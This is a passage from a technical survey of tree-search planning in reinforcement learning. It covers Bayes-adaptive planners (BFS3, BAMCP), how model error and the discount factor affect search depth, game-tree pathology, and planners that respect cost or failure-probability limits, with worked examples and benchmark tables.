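*Learning is planning* (Asmuth and Littman, 2012) introduced BFS3, which has a weaker guarantee that still holds under a limited budget. BFS3 maintains upper and lower bounds on the value of every node. It follows the action with the highest upper bound, then moves to the possible next state whose value is most uncertain. With t trajectories of depth d, K actions and C samples per action, each decision takes at most tdK²C² samples. For t = 1,000, d = 15, K = 4 and C = 5, the limit is 6 million samples. In the worst case t has to be K^d, which raises the limit to about 6 × 10^12.

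The theorem assumes that this budget would be enough to plan accurately if the agent knew the true MDP, and that N observations of any state-action pair make the belief about its outcomes accurate. BFS3 then acts approximately Bayes-optimally, with high probability, on all but a polynomial number of steps. The idea is that a search that stops early can only overestimate a value. If an estimate is wrong, the agent still has something to learn below that node, and it either avoids the node or goes there and learns.

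With N = 10, a 5 × 5 grid with four actions allows 1,000 observations that change the belief. At γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 steps, so the agent could act badly throughout those steps, which matter most, and still satisfy the theorem. Asmuth and Littman call their assumption that a small budget is sufficient theoretically dubious but practically reasonable. In Wumpus World, a small maze with hidden pits and a monster, raising the number of trajectories per step from 500 to 1,000 and then 5,000 increased the average reward from 0.267 to 0.358 and 0.499. A tuned exploration bonus averaged 0.508.

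### How BAMCP compared

Guez and colleagues tested BAMCP against BFS3 and two methods that do not search over future beliefs. SBOSS combines several sampled models into one optimistic model, and BEB plans with an average model and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. The planners had between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds per step, depending on the problem. These are total rewards at each method's best settings:

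| Method | Double loop, 9 states | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Maze, 264 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
| SBOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| BEB | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 184.6 |

On the double loop, BAMCP and BEB are nearly tied. The best earlier published score for the maze was 817.6, reported without timing information, so BAMCP's lead there is smaller than it appears in the table. BAMCP used the same exploration constant throughout, while BEB needed a different bonus for each problem.

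BFS3 did badly in the maze because every reward near the start is zero. Its upper bounds stay too high until it has expanded the whole tree to the depth of the solution, even if one trajectory has already reached the solution. BAMCP starts to favour a successful path as soon as a simulation finds one.

BAMCP also handled an infinite grid in which rewards in the same row or column were correlated. Updating beliefs at every node would have taken a great deal of computation in this task. The agent collected more reward when it had more planning time, and less when it started with the wrong beliefs about rows and columns.

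### When the benefit lies too deep

In the earlier example with options A and B, suppose B has a 0.2 chance of being good. A planner that looks only four steps ahead values the best plan that starts with B at 1.66 and choosing A throughout at 1.72, so it chooses A. A five-step planner values them at 2.06 and 2.05, so it tries B. The four-step planner chooses A again at every later step because A's payoff gives it no new information. It never discovers whether B is good, and it gets 5 when 5.6 was available.

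A small number of simulations can have the same effect even without a short depth limit. Suppose a landowner can sell a plot for 50 or survey it for oil. The survey takes 20 days and earns nothing, and the owner can stop and sell on any day. Only after the result can the owner drill, which is worth 100 if there is oil and 0 if not. The chance of oil is 40%, and γ = 0.99 per day. Completing the survey and then choosing the better action is worth

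0.99^20 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50) = 57.3.

The survey is worthwhile whenever the chance of oil is above about 22%.

Suppose BAMCP uses random rollouts and runs 10,000 simulations, the most it used in the benchmark tests. Until a simulation reaches the survey's result, selling later always earns less than selling now, so the search continues the survey at most half the time at each node, as in the D-chain. The number of simulations still in the survey falls by at least half each day, and the stored tree extends at most 13 days into it. A rollout from there has a 1 in 128 chance of continuing for the remaining seven days. Rollouts from earlier nodes have even smaller chances, and the total chance that any simulation reaches the result is below 2%.

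So with a probability of at least 98%, no simulation reaches a survey result. In that case, the belief is 40% at every node the search visits, and BAMCP recommends selling. A planner that treated the 40% as final would do the same, because drilling would then be worth 40 and selling 50. Unless a rollout happens to reach the result first, BAMCP needs at least 2^20 (about a million) simulations to add it to the tree.

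The choice also depends on how leaves are valued. Bayesian sparse sampling's rule would value an unfinished survey as though the owner could learn nothing more, which again favours selling. BFS3 would start with an upper bound of 100 on the unexplored part and, if its depth limit allowed, follow the survey to its result on the first trajectory. With a shorter limit it would still begin the survey, but would do so even if the chance of oil were 1%. Asmuth and Littman describe UCT as typically exploring too little, and the survey example shows one way that can happen. A learned value function that takes the belief as an input could include the value of future learning in BAMCP's leaf values. In *Bayes-Adaptive Simulation-based Search with Value Function Approximation*, Guez, Heess and colleagues combined search with such a function, and their method outperformed earlier ones on bandits and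 simple control tasks.

### Search with learned models

More recent planners use neural networks trained on data as their models. In *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) train several models on a fixed dataset and give each a weight. After every simulated step, the planner multiplies each weight by the probability its model gave to the simulated outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It also lowers rewards where the models disagree.

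This planner cannot use root sampling. States and actions are continuous, so the search keeps a short list of next states for each action and often returns to the least visited state on the list. It picks that state regardless of which model was drawn at the root, so the models that reach a node are no longer weighted by how well they predict the outcomes leading to it. Updating the model weights at every node solves the problem and takes little compute when there are only a few models.

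For E simulations of depth d, Chen and colleagues bound the error at the root by

C₀E^(−g) + γ^d ε_V,

where ε_V is the largest error of the leaf values and C₀ and g are positive constants. The bound is relative to the optimal value with the lowered rewards. It holds with a probability that approaches 1 very quickly as E grows, but without values for the constants it does not give a budget.

On 12 simulated robot-control tasks, the method averaged 80.3 points, against 76.5 for the best competing method in the main comparison. On three tasks in a simulated fusion reactor, where scores closer to zero are better, it averaged −20.6. Removing the search lowered the average to −28.0, and removing the belief updates as well lowered it to −71.0, so most of the gain on the reactor tasks came from updating beliefs. The method ran the search only during training and used the results to train a network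 that chooses actions directly.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also trains on simulations from several learned models, but without tree search. Like BAMCP, it keeps the same model for a whole simulation instead of switching at each step. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to represent the belief and replaces the tree with a population of simulated trajectories that the planner repeatedly reweights. On a function-optimization task and a grid world, larger planning budgets made learning faster, measured in both real steps and running time.

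*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) adapts BAMCP to tasks such as "reach the goal and always avoid the hazard". The tree tracks progress on the task as well as the state and belief. A simulation ends with a value of 0 once failure is certain or it reaches the depth limit. In problems with discrete states, leaf values come from rollouts with the same limit, so a plan that would complete the task one step past the limit gets the same value as one that has already failed.

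## Why a shorter horizon can help when the model is wrong

The guarantees so far compare a planner's choice with the best action in its simulator. If the simulator is wrong, a planner can meet such a guarantee and still act badly, and a more thorough search can lower the real return. Suppose the owner of the worn machine has a simulator in which servicing always leaves the machine good, but in reality the service does nothing. Three days remain. An exact planner services the machine on the first day, finds it still worn, services it again and runs it only on the last day, for a discounted return of 0.162. A planner that looks one day ahead runs it every day and gets 0.542. (A Bayes-adaptive planner could revise its beliefs after the first failed service, but the planners in this section keep one fixed model.)

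Errors in the leaf evaluation, by contrast, are usually a reason to search deeper. With an accurate simulator, a deeper search has a better guarantee because discounting shrinks those errors. When both the simulator and the leaf evaluation have errors, the planner has to compromise on depth, because searching deeper means relying less on the evaluation and more on the simulator.

### How simulator errors compound

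If a simulator produces the wrong next state 2% of the time, a simulated trajectory has an 82% chance of being entirely right after 10 steps and a 36% chance after 50. The effect on values grows even faster with the horizon. If the simulator gives wrong next states a total probability of at most ε for every action, one step changes a policy's value by at most γεVmax, and these errors add up to at most γεVmax/(1−γ) over the effective horizon. With ε = 0.02 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 1.8 at γ = 0.9, where values reach 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 198, which is uninformative because no value can exceed 100.

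*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, warns that model errors may compound when designers train a model without regard to how the planner will use it. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets a separate planning horizon for each state, based on the largest cumulative model error around it. In its experiments, this method learned policies more efficiently than model-based and model-free baselines did.

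### A bound with two opposing terms

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analysed a planner that estimates its model from data. The planner has the true rewards, which lie between 0 and Rmax, and n sampled next states for each of K actions in each of N states. It solves the estimated model exactly with a discount factor γ, but its real performance counts with a factor γ_eval ≥ γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss from any starting state is at most

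Rmax (γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2NK|Π_γ|/δ)/(2n)),

where |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount γ.

The left-hand term is the loss from planning with a shorter horizon. It equals Rmax times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γ_eval) and 1/(1−γ), and is zero when the planner uses the true discount. The other term is the estimation error. It contains one factor of 1/(1−γ) because values range up to Rmax/(1−γ), which makes sample averages noisier. It contains a second because one-step errors add up over the horizon. As in sparse sampling, the factor of 2 allows for errors in opposite directions.

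### Fewer policies to choose from

In supervised learning, a curve with many adjustable parameters can fit the noise in a small dataset, and using simpler curves reduces this overfitting. Jiang and colleagues show that lowering the discount factor γ restricts policies in a similar way. For a problem with N states and K actions, they fix the rewards and count the policies that would be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so if each state has a single action with the highest reward, only one policy qualifies. The set never shrinks as γ rises. For γ close enough to 1, it contains at least K^(N−2) of the K^N policies, provided that the highest reward is not available in every state. With ten states and two actions, the count rises from 1 to at least 256 out of 1,024.

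In the machine problem with no final day, no transition probabilities can make servicing optimal when γ is below 0.2. Servicing a worn machine gives up 0.2 today, and having a good machine tomorrow instead of a worn one is worth at most 1 if the owner could service it tomorrow anyway, or at most γ after discounting. Misleading data cannot make a planner with such a low discount factor service a machine, but the planner would also never service one when servicing works.

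The set of policies that can be optimal never shrinks as the discount factor γ increases, because any problem can be slowed down. A policy that is optimal at γ = 0.9 is also optimal at γ = 0.99 in a version of the problem where every action leaves the state unchanged about 91% of the time and otherwise works as before.

The count requires known rewards, because with arbitrary rewards every policy could be optimal at every γ. For estimated rewards, Jiang and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces the count with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random noise. In their simulations this measure also rose with γ, but they did not prove that it always does.

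### The bound in numbers

Take γ_eval = 0.99, Rmax = 1 and a value of 0.01 for the square root, the sampling factor. Holding that factor fixed gives:

| γ | Shortsightedness | Estimation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.08 | 98.08 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 2 | 92 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| 0.96 | 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

With h = 1/(1−γ), the total is 100 − h + 0.02h², which is smallest at h = 25, or γ = 0.96. In practice, the sampling factor also rises with γ because more policies become possible, which favours a somewhat lower γ.

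No policy can lose more than 100 here, so the bound of 200 at the true discount is uninformative, and 87.5 is only slightly better than no guarantee. The theorem shows only that the guarantee is best at an intermediate discount. The policy computed at 0.99 could still lose far less than 200, and even less than the one computed at 0.96. With a fixed sampling factor, a discount below the true one gives a smaller bound only if that factor is above 0.0025, and the smallest bound is then always above 50.

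Even a factor of 0.01 requires about 68,000 samples of each action in each state, for ten states, two actions, all 1,024 policies and δ = 0.05. With 20 samples, the bound is smallest at γ = 0, where it is 99.8. The shortsightedness term also often overstates the loss, because it measures a change in values, which need not change the best action. If every reward is 1, the term is 90 at γ = 0.9, yet every policy is optimal. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss when the model is accurate.

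### What happened in experiments

The experiments are better evidence that a lower discount can help, because they measure real losses. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and set γ_eval to 0.99. For each MDP they drew 1,000 datasets of each size, from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten random steps. They estimated a model from each dataset and solved it exactly at discounts from 0 to 0.99. The best discount rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65. Planning with the true discount gave worse policies even though computation was not a constraint.

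The best discount depends on the problem and the data. Jiang and colleagues chose it by cross-validation. They estimated one model from two thirds of the data, solved it at each candidate discount, and scored the resulting policies in a second model estimated from the remaining third. This came close to the best fixed discount at every data size. They warn that the scores are biased because a small validation set can make the world look less random than it is, which favours shortsighted policies.

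A lower discount can also help when the simulator is right and the errors are in the value function. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer (2008) trained a Tetris player by approximate value iteration, which repeatedly fits a simple function to estimated values. Every cleared line counts equally in Tetris, so the natural discount is 1. The player cleared about 4,000 lines per game with that discount and slightly more than 20,000 with discounts between 0.84 and 0.88.

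Petrik and Scherrer derive a bound with the same shortsightedness term and an approximation term that grows as 1/(1−γ)³, where γ is the planning discount. For a true discount of 0.9, rewards up to 10 and a fitting error of 1% of the largest possible value, the bound is lowest, at about 69, when γ is near 0.77, and it reaches 180 when γ is 0.9. But they also show that the real approximation error can grow no faster than 1/(1−γ), so the bound alone does not explain the result.

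Their other explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sparse. Clearing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, while the fitted function has errors at every step, so a lower discount may remove more error than reward. Their numerical example, which assumes a true discount of 0.99, predicts an improvement only when the fitting error is at least 40% of the largest possible value. A constant function would have an error of at most 50%, so this explanation is also incomplete.

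### When a lower discount misleads

Planning with a discount of 0.9 when the true one is 0.99 is equivalent to keeping the true discount but assuming that every step has a 9% chance of ending the problem with no further reward. This penalizes all delayed rewards, however strong the evidence for them. For example, the landowner who should survey for oil at γ = 0.99 per day would sell at any planning discount below 0.983, even with a perfect model of the survey.

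Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact description of this effect for temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a value estimate V̂(s) towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Lowering the discount from γ_eval to γ produces the same updates as keeping γ_eval and adding a penalty of

((γ_eval − γ)/(2γ)) × V̂(s)²,

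with suitably rescaled rewards and step sizes. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.05V̂(s)². The learner applies it each time a state appears in the data, so rarely visited states, whose estimates are least reliable, get the weakest correction.

In small grid worlds, Amit and colleagues found that a lower discount factor helped most when data were scarce and spread evenly over the states, and when trajectories moved slowly through the state space. An ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters worked about as well. In simulated robot control, discount factors of around 0.99 were best with 200,000 steps of experience, and lower ones were generally better with fewer steps, although results varied widely between tasks.

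Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, found the same weakness in planners that estimate a model. They prove that planning with a discount of (1−ε)γ gives the same optimal policy as keeping γ and replacing the estimated transition probabilities T with

(1 − ε)T + εT₀,

where T₀ is any distribution over next states that is the same for all states and actions. The added part increases every action value by the same constant, so it cannot change which action is best.

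Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 gives T₀ a weight of 9%. This is like adding one imaginary observation for an action with 10 real ones, or 100 for an action with 1,000. A conventional Bayesian prior worth 10 observations would instead have a weight of 50% in the first case and 1% in the second. The distortion from a fixed lower discount therefore persists even with unlimited data. Using the same T₀ for every action also makes the actions' effects look more alike, which is a serious mistake when one action reliably leads somewhere valuable and another doesn't.

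Rathnam and colleagues instead propose choosing a weight for each state and action that minimizes the expected squared error of the estimated transition probabilities. If an action leads to two of ten states with equal probability, the best weight on a uniform T₀ is 11% after 10 observations and 0.1% after 1,000. Computing these weights requires an estimate of the true probabilities, but in simulations they still reduced the loss compared with a single weight for all actions. The method's versions for learners without a model did worse than a single fixed weight.

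*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a bound that supports using a lower discount factor when a dataset is small or covers the problem poorly. This is compatible with the warning about uneven data, because a low discount factor may be the best single setting for such a dataset and still be worse than a correction that varies between actions.

### Discount, depth and number of simulations

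A lower discount factor, a shallower tree and fewer simulations can all keep a planner from pursuing distant rewards, but in different ways. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 immediately. Action B gives nothing at first, but leads to a reward of 2 on the fifth step if the planner picks the right one of two actions on each of the four steps after B. At γ = 0.9, B is worth 1.31.

| Limit on the planner | Estimated value of B | Choice |
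|---|---|---|
| none | 1.31 | B |
| discount lowered to 0.8 | 0.82 | A |
| depth 4, leaves valued at 0 | 0 | A |
| depth 4, accurate leaf values | 1.31 | B |
| ten random simulations of B, keeping the best return | 1.31 with probability 48%, otherwise 0 | B or A |

If the payoff of 2 exists only in the simulator, the lower discount prevents the mistake at any budget. The depth limit prevents it only if the leaf values don't contain the same error. The small number of simulations prevents it about half the time, and less often as the budget grows. If the payoff is real, any of the three can cause the planner to miss it.

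Jiang and colleagues ran UCT with an accurate simulator on RockSample, a task in which a robot looks for valuable rocks on a grid. They tried search depths up to 20 with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations. For each number of simulations, an intermediate depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. A tree built from few simulations is itself an inaccurate model of the problem, so a shallower search may do better even if the simulator is perfect.

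*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) separates the settings further in experiments with MuZero. The three settings are the number of simulations, the depth at which the search stops and uses a learned value, and the depth down to which the search balances exploration against estimated value before the learned policy starts choosing actions.

### When looking further ahead makes play worse

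Deeper search can also hurt when the simulator is perfect and only the leaf evaluation is wrong. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) proved this for minimax search on an infinite family of regular game trees, assuming that evaluation errors are independent. As the search gets deeper without reaching the end of the game, the chance of choosing a correct move approaches that of a random choice.

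The error formulas of Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, make the mechanism easy to follow. Take a game with two moves in every position. In a won position exactly one move keeps the win, and in a lost position both moves lose. An evaluator labels positions as won or lost for the player to move and is wrong 10% of the time. Let w be the chance that a search mislabels a won position and l the chance that it mislabels a lost one. Searching one level deeper changes them to

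w′ = l(1 − w) and l′ = 1 − (1 − w)².

A lost position is especially easy to misjudge because a mistake about either move makes it look won. After one level, w is 0.09 and l is 0.19, and after two levels both are about 0.17. If the player breaks ties at random, the chance of finding the winning move is 1 − (w + l)/2, where w and l are the values for the search below each move. This chance falls from 90% with a one-move search to 86% with two moves, 73% with five and 53% with ten.

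Real games seldom behave this badly, and similarity between neighbouring positions is probably the main reason. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, compared two kinds of artificial game. In P-games, the final positions are wins or losses independently of one another. In N-games, each move adds or subtracts a point and the total decides the winner, so positions that share most of their moves tend to have the same outcome. These are the shares of correct decisions seven moves from the end:

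| Search depth | P-games, 2 moves per position | P-games, 5 moves | N-games, 5 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The sudden rise at depth 6 occurs because the evaluator is exact one move from the end.

Pathology also occurs in some real games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found it in two chess endgames, kalah (an African board game) and the eight-puzzle (a one-player sliding-tile puzzle). Zuckerman and colleagues report that it affected 5.5% to 9.2% of the chess positions and 19.7% of the puzzle positions. They also describe kalah as the first real game to show it consistently when players have enough moves to choose from. *Thinking Too Much* describes pathology as a practical problem in pathfinding, where there is no opponent.

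More search does not always hurt minimax and UCT on the same games. In the artificial games where Nguyen and Ramanujan found that UCT got worse with more iterations, minimax also got worse with depth, particularly when at least 70% of the alternatives to the best move were losing. On P-games, however, UCT showed few signs of getting worse with more search.

Zuckerman and colleagues propose estimating each node's error as well as its value, and stopping the search wherever another level would increase that error. In their experiments, this method avoided the decline and chose correct moves more often than ordinary minimax.

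### Search in learned models

A learned model can be accurate for the actions an agent usually takes and unreliable elsewhere. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tests this by running MuZero's search with and without its prior. Without the prior, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and in the Atari game Breakout, but worked to some degree in Cart Pole, a simpler balancing task. With the prior and enough simulations, search did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

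One explanation the paper suggests is that the prior keeps the search away from actions for which the model is less accurate. If so, this effect weakens as the simulation budget grows, because AlphaZero's rule gives the prior less weight as simulations accumulate. A longer search or a larger exploration constant can help on the D-chain, but it would then also lead the planner into parts of the model that its training data never covered.

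## Cost limits and risk measures under a finite number of simulations

In many problems an action has a cost, such as fuel used or damage done, as well as a reward, and the planner must keep the cost within a limit. A search may choose a poor action if it underestimates a reward, and may exceed the limit if it underestimates a cost.

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a cost to every step of an ordinary MDP. The planner looks for the policy that maximizes

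E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ Δ,

where r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t and Δ is the limit. This limits only the average cost. Suppose one plan always costs 1, while another costs 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing:

| Measure of cost | Steady plan | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a cost above 50 | 0 | 1% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of outcomes | 1 | 20 |
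| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 1 | 54 |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost over the worst 1 − α fraction of outcomes. Entropic risk is (1/β) ln E[e^(βZ)] for a random cost Z. It is close to the expected cost when β is small and approaches the worst possible cost as β grows.

### Measures that a tree can back up

Tree search works from the leaves to the root, so it needs a measure that each node can compute from its children's values. Three of the four measures have this property:

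- Expected cost is the cost now plus the discounted expected cost later.
- The probability of failure is p + (1 − p)F′, where p is the chance of failing now and F′ the chance of failing later after surviving this step.
- Entropic risk at level β is the cost now plus γ times the entropic risk of later costs at level βγ.

Santos and colleagues describe entropic risk as the only risk measure that decomposes in this way. (Expected cost and worst-case cost are its two limits.)

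Applying CVaR step by step can give a different value from applying it to the total cost. Suppose a plan involves two fair coin flips and costs 1 if both land heads, and 0 otherwise. Over the worst half of outcomes, the average cost is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If CVaR is instead applied one flip at a time, the value after a first head is 1, because the worst half of the remaining outcomes is a second head. The worst half of first flips is a head, so the value for the whole plan is also 1. A search that applied a limit of 0.6 at every node would therefore reject this plan, even though the CVaR of its total cost is only 0.5. A planner can avoid this by including the cost so far in the state, but this enlarges the state space and means fewer states repeat.

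Even when the limit Δ applies to expected cost, one branch may exceed it if others cost less, so the planner must divide the allowed cost among branches. The best policy may also have to be random. For example, a risky action might have a reward and cost of 1, and a safe action a reward and cost of 0. If Δ = 0.5, choosing each with equal probability meets the limit and earns 0.5 on average, while the only fixed choice that meets the limit, the safe action, earns 0.

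### A price on cost

CC-POMCP, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, introduced, extends POMCP by putting a price λ on cost. It searches for the highest reward minus λ times cost, and adjusts the price after every simulation:

λ ← λ + αₙ(Q_C − Δ),

where Q_C is the estimated cost of the root action it currently prefers and αₙ is a shrinking step size. The price rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. In the example above, the search prefers the risky action whenever λ is below 1 and the safe one whenever it is above 1. At λ = 1 they tie, and CC-POMCP mixes them so that their average cost equals the limit.

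Lee and colleagues prove that λ approaches its best value as the number of simulations grows. Their theorem assumes that the error in UCT's cost estimates is of order ln t/t after t simulations, a rate claimed in 2006 with a proof that fails. It also assumes that the search starts a new tree whenever λ changes, but their pseudocode does not do this. The theorem does not bound the cost after any given number of simulations.

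A single Lagrange multiplier λ for the whole tree can also be wrong for parts of it. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) gives an example in which the best sequence of actions needs a different λ after the first step, and proposes a separate λ for each node.

CC-POMCP can also exceed the limit because of how it updates its allowance after a real step. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Δ = 0.5 where the first action leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, a cost of 1 is unavoidable. This uses up the whole allowance in expectation, so the agent should incur no cost in the other state. CC-POMCP keeps an allowance of 0.5 in both states, so its expected cost is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75.

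### Trade-off curves at every node

Threshold UCT, the planner that Kurečka and colleagues propose, stores a curve at each node instead of using one price. The curve shows the highest expected reward for each level of expected cost, and the search uses it as follows:

1. To back up an action's value, combine the curves of its possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Then combine the actions' curves and discard every point that some mixture of others beats.
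2. To choose an action, find the two corners of the curve with costs just below and just above the allowance, and mix their actions so that the expected cost equals the allowance.
3. After a real step, set the new allowance to the cost that the plan had assigned to the state that occurred, adjusting it if the old allowance was too large to use or too small to meet.

Suppose the root's curve has corners at (cost, reward) = (0, 0), (0.4, 3) and (1, 5), and the cost allowance is 0.55. The planner takes the third corner's action with probability (0.55 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 25% and the second corner's action otherwise, which gives an expected reward of 3.5.

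Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some policy meets the cost limit Δ, then for every ε > 0, some number of simulations per decision keeps the expected cost below Δ + ε. The proof relies on the search visiting every possible history often enough, but it does not give the number of simulations required. With few simulations, the cost estimates are likely to be too low, because every new leaf starts with an imaginary option that has no cost and no reward.

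The tests covered Threshold UCT, CC-POMCP and RAMCP. RAMCP, from *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018), uses costs only when it chooses an action, not while it builds the tree. In "Avoid", a robot collects gold in a maze with traps that may destroy it. In "SoftAvoid", the traps have a fixed cost instead. In "Manhattan", a vehicle accepts jobs and incurs a cost for late arrivals. The first percentage is the share of test settings in which the average cost over 300 runs was within the limit. The second is the share in which a statistical test ruled out an expected cost more than 0.05 above the limit.

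| Task | Threshold UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small maps | 78%, 87% | 59%, 64% | 69%, 79% |
| Avoid, large maps | 76%, 94% | 77%, 94% | 40%, 59% |
| SoftAvoid, small maps | 96%, 99% | 92%, 97% | 70%, 90% |
| SoftAvoid, large maps | 81%, 100% | 91%, 100% | 52%, 67% |
| Manhattan | 75%, 100% | 94%, 100% | 25%, 45% |

These results are from the longest time limits, which allowed between about 350 and 7,000 simulations per decision. The first percentage is a harsh test of Threshold UCT, because a planner that uses its whole allowance will exceed it slightly about half the time by chance. CC-POMCP did well in Manhattan because it refused almost every job, and its reward there was as little as a tenth of Threshold UCT's.

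More simulations usually helped Threshold UCT keep its average cost within the limit. On the large Avoid maps, it did so in 49% of settings with 283 simulations per decision and in 76% with 1,017. On the large SoftAvoid maps, however, the share fell from 86% to 81%.

### A cost critic trained in advance

A planner can also learn to predict costs before deployment, when it has more time. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) trains an ensemble of neural networks on a detailed simulator that is too slow for planning. During search, the planner adds the cost so far on a path to the predicted cost of each new action and removes the action if the total exceeds Δ. Limiting each path in this way is stricter than limiting the average over all paths.

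On RockSample, C-MCTS needed far fewer simulations than CC-POMCP. In the smallest version, it earned 13.93 with 1,024 simulations, while CC-POMCP earned 13.72 with about a million. Each C-MCTS simulation takes longer because the networks have to make predictions, and Parthasarathy and colleagues did not compare running times.

C-MCTS and CC-POMCP were also tested on a grid where wind pushed the agent down with probability 30%. The fast simulator used for planning had no wind, and the detailed one had wind with probability 25%. With 512 simulations per decision, C-MCTS never entered an unsafe square in 100 episodes. CC-POMCP did, even with about a million simulations, because its cost estimates came from the simulator without wind.

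C-MCTS has only brief proof sketches, which cover the limit of infinite training and search. According to one sketch, if the networks underestimate an action's cost, the agent will eventually take that action in training, and the new data will correct the error. This process cannot correct errors for actions the agent never tries.

C-MCTS also ignores a prediction when the networks disagree too much, and leaves the action in the tree, so unfamiliar actions count as permitted. When Parthasarathy and colleagues made the planner ignore predictions with a standard deviation above 0.1, the average cost exceeded the limit, but it stayed within the limit with a cut-off of 0.5.

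### Limits on the probability of failure

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) adapts AlphaZero to problems with hidden states and a limit Δ₀ on the probability of failure. Its network predicts this probability along with the value and the prior. The search averages the predicted failure probabilities for each action to get an estimate F, and applies AlphaZero's selection rule only to actions whose F is within a threshold.

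The threshold starts at Δ₀. During the search, it rises by η(1 − Δ₀) each time the latest action's F exceeds it and falls by ηΔ₀ otherwise, where η is a step size. With Δ₀ = 0.01, one rise is as large as 99 falls. The planner keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest F it has found, so at least one action always qualifies, even if every action has an estimated failure probability of at least 20%. It never applies a threshold below Δ₀.

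Moss and colleagues cite a convergence theorem for this kind of update, but the theorem does not limit the agent's failure rate. If the threshold stays bounded, its rises and falls must nearly balance, so the estimate F exceeds this moving threshold in about 1% of updates. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that approximation errors may cause deviations from the target.

They measured these failure rates over 100 runs:

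| Problem | Target | ConstrainedZero | Fixed threshold | Search without the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a position with noisy sensors | 1% | 1% | 66% | 1% |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 1% | 0% | 3% | 32% |
| Storing CO₂ underground | 5% | 5% | 69% | 100% |

The fixed threshold may have performed so badly because the rule gives every forbidden action a score of 0. When all actions are forbidden, their scores are equal and the choice is arbitrary.

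A hundred runs are too few to confirm a failure rate below 1%. Even if none of them fail, the true rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. Confirming the 1% target at the same confidence would take 299 runs without a failure.

### Catastrophes that the search never samples

The same arithmetic applies within a search. If an action causes a catastrophe once in a thousand simulations, the chance that 800 simulations of it include none is

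0.999^800 = 45%.

If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of occurring in each simulation, detecting it at least once with 95% probability takes ln 0.05/ln 0.999, or about 3,000, simulations. Estimating its probability to within about 10% takes around 100,000.

Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with a cost of 1,000, and no other costs. Its expected cost is 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.5. After 800 simulations, there is a 45% chance that the catastrophe has never occurred, in which case the estimated cost is 0 and the action appears to meet the limit. Otherwise the estimate is at least 1.25.

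A search usually divides its simulations among several actions, which makes rare catastrophes harder to detect. If ten actions each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and each gets 80 simulations, each has a 92% chance of appearing harmless. The search then favours the actions whose simulations included no catastrophe. An agent that takes such an action 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

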